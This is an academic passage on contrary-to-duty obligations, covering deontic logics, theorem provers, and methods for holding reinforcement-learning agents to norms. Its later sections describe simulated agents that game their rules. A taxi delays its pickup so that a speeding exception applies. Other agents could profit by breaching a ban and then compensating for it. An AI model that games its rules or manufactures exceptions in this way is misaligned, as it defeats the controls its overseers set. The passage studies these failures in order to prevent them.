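Engineers often describe the behaviour of hardware and software in linear temporal logic, where Gφ means that φ is true now and at every later time, and Fφ means that φ is true now or at some later time. They then use a model checker, a program that tests whether every possible run of a system satisfies a formula. One could try to check an agent's compliance in the same way, using G for duties it must respect throughout, such as a ban on collecting data, and F for duties it must fulfil at least once, such as deleting data.

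Governatori argues that this can go wrong, using a fictional Privacy Act based on Australian privacy principles. The Act has three sections:

1. Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it makes good the illegal collection.
3. Collecting medical information is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

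A company with no court order collects personal and medical information at the same time, then destroys the personal information without looking at it. This remedies the breach of collecting personal information. But because the company never had permission to collect personal information, it also had no permission to collect medical information, and the Act offers no remedy for that. About a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, agreed with this reading.

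Let A mean that the company collects personal information, B that it destroys it, C that it has a court order, and D that it collects medical information. If G¬A means that collection is forbidden, then permission, the absence of a ban, should be ¬G¬A, which is equivalent to FA. Governatori's formalisation has four parts:

1. ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B)
2. C → FA
3. G¬A → G¬D
4. FA → FD

Here ¬A ⊗ B is true if A never happens, or if A happens and B happens at the same time or later. The company's behaviour satisfies all four formulas. The first is true because the company destroyed the personal information, and the second because it had no court order. The third is true because the company collected personal information, which makes G¬A false. The fourth is true because the company also collected medical information. A model checker would therefore pass this illegal behaviour as compliant.

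The problem comes from using F for permission. FA is supposed to mean that the company may collect personal information, but it is true whenever the company does collect it, so even illegal collection counts as permitted.

Governatori concludes only that this formalisation fails, not that temporal logic cannot represent the Act. The formula G(D→C), which means that nobody ever collects medical information without a court order, gives the right verdict. But to write it, we first have to work out that a court order is the only way to get permission, and we would have to rewrite it if an amendment added another way. Governatori objects similarly to deriving formulas from a list of compliant runs, because people would have to do the legal reasoning by hand to make the list. It is more practical to use a system of rules to work out what is permitted at each moment and temporal logic to check the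 order of events.

He also suspects that the problem extends beyond temporal logic. An agent that commits a breach and then compensates for it is in a state that still counts as legal, so any logic that permits whatever happens in at least one legal state will permit the breach. He says the paradox is easy to reproduce in system D. The ordering account can avoid the paradox because it can rank a compensated breach below no breach, and only the best outcomes determine what is permitted.

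More generally, Governatori argues that norms differ from other constraints because a system can violate them without becoming inconsistent. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) nevertheless treats obligations as constraints, using answer set programming, a method in which a program's solutions are the sets of facts that satisfy its rules. The constraints apply to the accessible worlds, not directly to the actual one, so they do not by themselves rule out a breach. The paper also argues that we should never use an obligation as a premise. This would block the derivation of O(T) in Chisholm's example, but it would also mean giving up deontic detachment.

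### Networks of preferences

*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues, 2020) represents norms as conditional preferences. A CP-net is a compact way to store preferences such as "with meat I prefer red wine, and with fish I prefer white, all else being equal". Each variable has a node, with arrows into it from the variables its preference depends on and a table that gives the preferred value under each condition. An obligation O(A/B) becomes a preference for A over ¬A given B.

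For the data rules, the tables contain three entries:

- Not collecting is better than collecting.
- Given collection, deleting is better than not deleting.
- Given collection and no deletion, reporting is better than not reporting.

We can find breaches by looking in the tables for variables whose actual value is the worse one. If a variable is still open, the company is now obliged to bring about its better value.

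One whole outcome is better than another if we can get from the first to the second by changing one variable at a time, always for the worse. The three entries above do not rank a company that neither collects nor deletes data against one that collects data and deletes it, even though only the second has broken the law. The two outcomes differ in both collection and deletion, and the tables contain no preference about deletion when there has been no collection.

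We can fix this by adding that deletion and reporting don't matter when no rule requires them. Not collecting is then best, followed by collecting and deleting, collecting and only reporting, and collecting and doing neither.

Calegari and colleagues use the same distinction between indifference and silence to separate two kinds of permission. In their example, the mayor of Cattown bans dogs and expressly allows people to have a cat or not, so having a cat and not having one are equally good. No rule covers bobcats, so outcomes with and without a bobcat are incomparable. Having a cat is strongly permitted because a rule explicitly allows it, while having a bobcat is only weakly permitted because no rule bans it.

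In Chisholm's example, a CP-net allows only one ranking, from best to worst: going and telling, going without telling, doing neither, and telling without going. This matches the values of 10, 7, 5 and 2 used earlier, but van Fraassen's value rule also allows some other rankings. The "all else being equal" reading also settles Prakken and Sergot's example of the party and the taxes. If paying taxes is better than not paying, all else being equal, it is still better after Jones has missed the party.

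The same reading makes exceptions difficult. If it is always better not to eat with your fingers, but better to eat with them when there is asparagus, then at a dinner with asparagus each option is better than the other. The CP-net is inconsistent unless we restrict the general rule to dinners without asparagus.

Calegari and colleagues report that testing whether one outcome is better than another takes time proportional to the number of variables if every variable has two values and the arrows form a tree. The test still takes polynomial time if the arrows form a polytree, which has no loops even when we ignore the arrows' direction. In general, both this test and the test for consistency can be NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

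The data rules fall outside the easy cases because deletion depends on collection and reporting depends on both, so the arrows form a loop when we ignore their direction. The loop hardly matters with three variables, but it might in a large set of rules. We can remove it by replacing "deletes the data" with "still holds unlawful data after the deadline". Reporting then depends only on holding the data, and the arrows form a chain.

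### Theorem provers for conditional obligation

Ordering accounts can also run on a computer. Most of this work uses Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs in higher-order logic. This logic can quantify over properties as well as individuals, so it can describe the semantics of other logics. A sentence becomes a property of worlds, and O(A/B) becomes the statement that A is true in all the best worlds where B is true. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* defines all of system E, the logician Lennart Åqvist's basic logic of conditional obligation, in about 30 lines. A theorem guarantees that a formula is valid in system E exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic.

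Two tools then do most of the work. Sledgehammer looks for proofs, and Nitpick looks for models and counterexamples. Together they can help answer several kinds of question, which Parent lists:

- Can a given set of rules and facts all be true together?
- Is a formula valid?
- Does an obligation follow from the rules?
- Which properties of the ranking make an axiom valid?

In *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, Parent and Benzmüller (2023) used Sledgehammer to prove the axioms of system E, with some provers needing only milliseconds. They used Nitpick to find small counterexamples, often with three worlds, to stronger axioms that system E does not contain.

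Their experiments also bear on van Fraassen's reasons for avoiding the limit assumption. In system E, A is obligatory given B if A is true in all the best worlds where B is true. If there are no such best worlds, everything is true in all of them, so everything is obligatory given B. When B is possible, O(A/B) and O(¬A/B) can both hold only if there are no best worlds where B is true. Using Sledgehammer, they confirmed that such a conflict leads to deontic explosion. When they instead used Lewis's version of the value rule, which Parent credits to van Fraassen and Sven Danielsson as well, they found a counterexample to the explosion with Nitpick.

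If two regulations conflict, a compliance checker based on system E will derive that everything is obligatory, without reporting an inconsistency. Adding the limit assumption, which gives the stronger system F, makes the two obligations contradict each other, so the user can discover that the regulations clash.

Running van Fraassen's own logic requires an even stronger system. Ciabattoni, Olivetti and Parent note in *Dyadic Obligations* (2022) that his system CD is equivalent to Åqvist's system G. Under the value rule, G describes rankings that are transitive and compare every pair of worlds. Parent shows that adding the limit assumption to these rankings does not change which formulas are valid.

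The data rules cause no contradiction in any of these systems. Given collection and no deletion, a prover can confirm that the company ought to report. If we add that the data is medical, the duty to report no longer follows, because some ranking satisfies the three rules and makes reporting medical data worse than not reporting it. Nitpick can produce such a ranking as a counterexample. This strengthening problem is a serious weakness in a checker, since real cases always come with extra facts. Input/output logic and reparation chains do not have this problem.

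### What the provers cost and what they catch

Ciabattoni and colleagues proved that testing validity in system E is in co-NP, the same complexity class as testing validity in ordinary propositional logic. Every invalid formula has a counterexample small enough to check quickly. For a formula with n symbols, the number of worlds in the counterexample grows no faster than n².

Their method also builds the counterexamples, which can serve as explanations. For the gentle murder case, it finds a model with two worlds. Smith murders Jones gently in one and doesn't murder him in the other, which is better. All the premises are true in the first world, so they are consistent. To test whether Smith ought to murder Jones because he will, the method drops the ban on murder and searches for a model where the other premises are true and the conclusion is false. It finds the same two worlds, but now neither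 is better. Both therefore count as best, and one contains no murder, so murder is not obligatory.

These guarantees apply to propositional system E, not to the search in Isabelle/HOL. Higher-order logic is undecidable, so Sledgehammer may fail to find a proof that exists. But users can add quantifiers, combine logics and change the definition of obligation without writing a new prover. *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* tested one small example in system D and in Carmo and Jones's logic by changing only which definitions the file imported. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* uses this approach to verify the reasoning of language models, with several deontic logics available in the same framework.

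Benzmüller and colleagues use these tools to teach logic. Isabelle/HOL confirms the results in the first section's table for all four translations of Chisholm's sentences into system D. Students can also test whether "Jones does not go" follows from the three obligations. Nitpick finds a model in which the obligations hold and Jones goes, and another program draws it as a diagram.

They also let language models write first drafts of formalisations, which the provers then test. The provers can show that a draft doesn't support the intended conclusion or that it allows an unintended case, but not that the formulas mean the same as the original text. Students still have to judge that, as does a company that turns a privacy law into code.

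A prover also cannot correct a fault in the logic. *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* left open whether its prover for Carmo and Jones's logic could support practical applications. Kjos-Hanssen's later result about exam grades shows what could go wrong if someone used the 2022 version of the logic for the data rules. The company has four possible outcomes: it does not collect the data, collects and deletes it, keeps it and reports, or keeps it and says nothing.

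1. If the choice is between not collecting and deleting, it ought not to collect. This follows from the first rule.
2. If the choice is between reporting and saying nothing, it ought to report. This is the third rule.
3. In both cases, it ought to be that the company either does not collect or keeps the data and reports, so this also holds when all four outcomes are open.
4. Once the company has collected the data, it can still fulfil this duty by keeping the data and reporting, so the duty remains.

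The company therefore ought to keep the data and report it, although the second rule requires deleting it. Every step is valid in that version of the logic, so a prover would accept the conclusion. Kjos-Hanssen found the flaw by studying the output of a script in Maple, a computer algebra program. The conclusion does not follow under van Fraassen's value rule. If the four outcomes have the values 10, 6, 3 and 0, all three data rules hold, and a company that has collected the data ought to delete it.

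## Can an agent that learns from reward be held to contrary-to-duty norms?

A compliance checker finds breaches but doesn't make an agent avoid or correct them. If a program learns its own behaviour, the norms have to affect what it learns. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it takes an action in its current state, receives a number called a reward, and moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. A policy assigns an action to every state, and training aims to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones.

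The best policy chooses the best action in every state, including those a well-behaved agent would never choose to enter. This resembles van Fraassen's value rule, which compares only the outcomes that meet a condition. A penalty for each breach might therefore seem enough to teach an agent its contrary-to-duty obligations.

Penalizing an agent only for breaking the primary obligation isn't enough to hold it to a contrary-to-duty norm. Suppose an agent collects data. Collecting is worth 5 if the agent asks for consent and 8 if it doesn't, because asking takes time. The agent can then keep the data, which is worth another 2, or delete it, which is worth nothing.

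| What the agent does | No penalties | Penalty of 10 for collecting without consent | Further penalty of 3 for keeping such data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks, then keeps the data | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Asks, then deletes the data | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Doesn't ask, then deletes the data | 8 | −2 | −2 |
| Doesn't ask, then keeps the data | 10 | 0 | −3 |

The first penalty makes asking for consent the best choice. But the agent may still end up with unlawful data, for example if an action goes wrong. Keeping the data then gives a total of 0 and deleting it gives −2, so the agent keeps it. Raising the penalty from 10 to 1,000 doesn't change this choice, because the agent incurs the penalty either way. If keeping the data were worth nothing, the agent would be indifferent between keeping and deleting it.

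A second norm, with its own penalty for keeping unlawful data, makes deletion the better choice. But the agent's state must record how it got the data. If the state records only that the agent has data, the policy must prescribe the same action for lawful and unlawful data, and the penalty cannot apply to one without the other.

The size of the first penalty still matters. If it were 0.5, collecting without consent and then deleting the data would be worth 7.5, which is more than the 7 for asking. The agent would learn to break the ban on purpose and then delete the data as required. For any system that trains agents to follow norms, we should therefore ask whether it can express a contrary-to-duty norm, whether the primary norm stays in force after a breach, and whether the agent can learn to commit a breach because breaching and then fulfilling the secondary duty earns more reward than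 complying.

### Remembering the breach

In 2021 Emery Neufeld and colleagues built a "normative supervisor", a separate module that blocks forbidden actions. It passes the current facts and the norms to a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic, the logic that Governatori uses for chains of reparation. If every action is forbidden, the supervisor recommends those that violate the norms least.

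Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, moved the supervisor into training. The agent could now choose any action, but it was punished whenever the prover derived that the action was forbidden. Neufeld tested the method on a version of Pac-Man in which the player must not eat ghosts, although eating them raises the score. Two ways of combining the punishment with the score led to the same policy, and the method worked whatever the size of the punishment.

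The norms have the form O(A/B), so a designer can write down a contrary-to-duty norm, but the prover returns only yes or no. Suppose an agent under the cottage rules can leave the plot empty, put up a white fence or put up a brown one. Both fences violate the ban, so the agent receives the same punishment for either and has no reason to choose white. Counting violations solves this, because a white fence breaks one rule and a brown fence breaks two. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes a version of Neufeld's agent that receives the number of violations.

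The fence and its colour are visible at the same moment, but applying the data rules requires a memory of earlier events. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, provided one by adapting a technique named after the device that makes droids obey in *Star Wars*. A restraining bolt is a list of temporal logic formulas, each with a reward for making it true. The original bolts rewarded good behaviour, which works badly for conditional norms. An agent also complies with such a norm when its condition is false, so it could prolong a task to keep collecting rewards. The adapted bolts instead penalise breaches. For O(A/B), the formula describing a breach is F(B∧¬A), which means that at some time B is true and A is false.

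A program can turn each formula into a small machine that follows events. For the rule that an agent must delete unlawful data by a deadline, the machine works like this:

1. It starts in an idle state.
2. If the agent collects data without consent, the machine moves to a state that means "deletion owed".
3. If the agent deletes the data in time, the machine returns to idle.
4. If the deadline comes first, the agent pays a penalty and the machine returns to idle.

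The machine's state becomes part of the agent's state, so the policy can prescribe one action when deletion is required and another when it isn't. The 2024 paper includes contrary-to-duty obligations among its case studies.

In step 4 the machine also loses its record of the unlawful data. The third data rule, which requires a report after a missed deadline, therefore needs its own formula that mentions both the collection and the missed deadline. Each extra machine multiplies the number of states the agent has to learn about, so ten machines with two states each would multiply it by 1,024.

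Methods that store a separate value for every state and action scale poorly to large numbers of states. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, replaced the table of values with neural networks. They trained agents in a Pac-Man maze of 5 by 18 squares with 55 food pellets, two ghosts and two power pellets.

Whether the primary norm still guides the agent after a breach depends on the kind of norm. If the ban on fences applies only to the act of building one, the agent is penalised once and has no further reason to take the fence down. Restraining bolts can also represent a continuing duty, such as keeping the plot free of fences until the end of a tenancy. After a breach of such a duty, the machine returns to its previous state instead of to idle, so the agent is penalised again at every step until it removes the fence.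 The ban and the rule about colour then apply together, as they should.

### Can reward buy a breach?

The penalties in the 2024 bolts were set by trial and error, so a breach could still earn the agent more reward than compliance. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, treated each norm as a separate objective and calculated how large the penalties had to be. In the data example, they would need to find that the first penalty must be greater than 1.

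They call a policy maximally compliant if it is optimal for every norm, and prove that such a policy minimizes the expected number of breaches of each norm. Such a policy exists whenever every state offers an action that is optimal for all the norms. The duties to ask for consent and to delete unlawful data meet this condition. An agent that always asks breaks neither duty, and one that has failed to ask can still delete the data without breaking the consent duty again. A contrary-to-duty norm therefore doesn't create a dilemma just because it conflicts with the ideal. The designers have to rank the norms to handle real dilemmas.

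In the theorem, later breaches count for less, just as later rewards do for the agent. If each step reduces the weight by a tenth, a breach ten steps away counts about a third as much as one now. An agent that cannot avoid a breach therefore has a reason to delay it.

A strict ranking of norms has another drawback when every course of action is risky. If leaving home slightly raises the chance of breaking the most important norm, the agent will stay at home, whatever its other duties. In the 2026 Pac-Man work, Neufeld and colleagues therefore let a large improvement on a lesser norm outweigh a slight worsening on a more important one. They searched for suitable penalties by testing samples. Allowing this trade-off is more sensible in a risky world, but strict priority no longer stops the agent from planning to break the more important norm.

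Alcaraz instead keeps violations and rewards separate. For each action, the agent learns to estimate the reward and the number of violations that will follow. It first selects the actions with the fewest expected violations and then, from these, the one with the highest expected reward. A higher reward can never outweigh an extra expected violation, so there is no penalty to adjust. In the data example, the agent would ask for consent. If it had already failed to ask, it would delete the data, as long as its state recorded the failure and a second norm counted keeping the data as another violation.

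Alcaraz argues that subtracting a penalty from the reward can always fail if rewards have no upper limit. Multiplying the reward by zero after a breach is no better, because it would raise a negative reward to zero and make two breaches no worse than one.

The system's norms are obligations, permissions and prohibitions, each with an optional condition. "Avatars" representing the views of different parties decide by argument whether a norm applies. For example, the police may hold that no one may stop on the road, and a taxi company may reply that taxis are an exception. The police can defeat this reply by pointing out a nearby parking space. If the ban still applies after the argument and the agent has stopped, the agent receives a violation.

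Alcaraz tested the system with a simulated taxi on a 10-by-10 grid. The taxi had to collect a passenger and drive to a building without driving on the pavement, speeding or stopping on the road. After two million training steps, it earned 77 out of a possible 79 points without any violation. In a second version of the task, it earned the maximum of 140.5 points.

None of these bans depends on the breach of another, so the tests do not show how the system handles contrary-to-duty norms. The notation could express one, such as a duty to report having driven on the pavement. But the taxi's state would also need a record of the breach, since it contains only the taxi's position, the items on the map, what the taxi is carrying and the approximate time. The primary norm stays in force after a breach because the system evaluates every norm again at each step.

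A more flexible version of the agent accepts actions within a set margin of the fewest possible violations. In one test, Alcaraz set the margin at one violation, and the taxi took a short cut over the pavement to earn more. With the same margin, an agent with the goal of having a fence could put up a white one but not a brown one. Putting up the white fence deliberately breaches the ban on fences, and the agent accepts it only because painting the fence white is easy.

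### Making an exception for oneself

Even without a margin, the taxi found a way around the speed limit. It was allowed to speed if it was late, so in the second version of the task it waited until evening before collecting its passenger. The delay made the exception apply, so the taxi broke no rules.

Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. In another example, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule, so it waits at a stop to pick up more passengers and then speeds. Counting violations cannot prevent this, because the tram commits none.

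To discourage it, Alcaraz holds the agent responsible for an exception if another action would have made it less likely. The agent still tries first to avoid violations. It then tries to avoid departing from norms that its own actions have set aside, and it considers reward last. Alcaraz compared several versions of this method on six small problems.

| What the agent considers | Problems with the desired behaviour |
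|---|---|
| Reward only | 1 of 6 |
| Violations, then exceptions it is responsible for, then reward | 4 of 6 |
| The same, but preferring a fully compliant route to a goal | 5 of 6 |
| The same, but excusing exceptions that serve another legitimate goal | 6 of 6 |

The last version gives a different result in a case about sharing energy. A household may buy from the national grid only if it has taken less than its best share from a common pool. One household takes less so that its neighbours can have more, and then buys from the grid. Alcaraz thinks this is acceptable, and suggests that anyone who disagrees should use the third version. Alcaraz designed both the problems and the desired answers, so the perfect score shows only that the last version fits this account of norm avoidance. The method may still miss some loopholes.

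Norm avoidance makes it more important to distinguish exceptions from violations. If a programmer mistakenly enters the rule about white fences as an exception to the ban, an agent that wants a fence can build a white one without violating the ban. Under the test of responsibility, this would count against the agent, because it created the exception itself. The test would not help if someone else had built the fence, since the agent would then have no reason to remove it. Alcaraz doubts that a program can easily tell an exception from a prima facie obligation without more expert knowledge.

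### After a constraint has failed

Another approach is to make the norm a constraint on the whole policy. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write norms in a logic that combines a logic of what an agent ought to see to with a probabilistic temporal logic. For example, a robot ought to see to it that its probability of avoiding a hazard until it reaches its goal is at least 0.85.

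Their method begins with any policy that satisfies the constraint. For each state it then does the following:

1. It calculates the probability of satisfying the constraint after each possible action.
2. It discards any action for which this probability is too low.
3. It chooses the remaining action with the highest expected reward, or sometimes picks one at random.

The method repeats these steps until the policy stops changing. Makarova and Abbas prove that, without the random choices, it ends with a policy that satisfies the constraint and that no single permitted change can improve. A better policy may still exist, but reaching it would require several changes at once. In a problem with four states, the method found the best policy. In a problem with six, where the robot had to avoid the hazard with a probability of at least 0.85, the method stopped at a worse one. Adding random choices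 helped, but even at the best setting only 42 of 100 runs found the best policy.

If the agent reaches a state from which it can no longer satisfy the constraint, the method allows every action, so no contrary-to-duty obligation applies. A robot that has entered the hazard is therefore guided only by its reward, like an agent that has already received a fixed penalty. The logic could express a second constraint, such as that the robot must send a report with sufficiently high probability whenever it has entered the hazard, but the experiments do not include one.

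The constraint also allows planned risk. If the required probability is 0.85, the agent can accept a 15% chance of failure whenever this increases its reward. In one four-state test, the required probability was 0.56, and the best policy satisfied the constraint with a probability of exactly 0.56.

A related paper, *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), does consider contrary-to-duty obligations. In its example, an agent ought to keep a medicine cabinet full, and if the cabinet is not full, it ought to place an order next. To check the secondary obligation, the researchers force the agent into a state where it has broken the primary one and test whether the secondary one holds there. The test is useful for any trained agent, because an agent that rarely breaks rules may give few other chances to see what it does afterwards.

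But in this logic an agent's obligations are whatever it would bring about by acting optimally for its reward. In the data example with only the first penalty, the optimal action after collecting data without consent is to keep it, so the logic would imply that the agent ought to keep it. The check can reveal that a secondary duty is missing, but the designers still have to change the rewards to add it.

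### Duties that follow from the facts

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, separates obligations from reward altogether by using Horty's default logic. An agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. It might push someone off the bridge, and people sometimes fall into the water, where they will drown unless the agent rescues them. Its norms are two default rules:

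- If someone is on the bridge, do not push them off.
- If someone is in the water, rescue them.

The agent can learn these rules from a "moral judge". If it walks past a drowning person, the judge tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the agent adds the second rule. The judge can also teach it which rule has priority when it cannot follow both. At each step, the agent works out its obligations from the facts and the rules. One part of the system can then block forbidden actions, while a separately trained neural network carries out rescues.

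Dargasz built a prototype and tested it in simulated bridge worlds. In these first experiments the agent learned the rules from the judge's feedback and acted on the obligations it derived.

Although neither rule mentions a breach, together they produce a contrary-to-duty obligation. If the agent pushes someone off the bridge into the water, it ought to rescue them. The agent doesn't need to remember the push, because it can see the person in the water. But it would have the same duty if the person had slipped, so having this duty doesn't mean the agent did anything wrong. The ban on pushing still applies to anyone else on the bridge, but no longer to the person in the water.

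As long as the system blocks every forbidden action, the agent cannot learn that easy rescues make pushing people worthwhile. The exception is when the two rules conflict. If someone is drowning and another person is blocking the bridge, an agent that prioritizes rescue may push the second person into the water to reach the first. Dargasz thinks this could be morally justifiable. The agent then has two people to rescue, but the two rules don't require it to do anything more for the second person, such as apologize. A rule requiring an apology would depend on whether the agent had pushed this person, which the agent would have to remember after the rescue.
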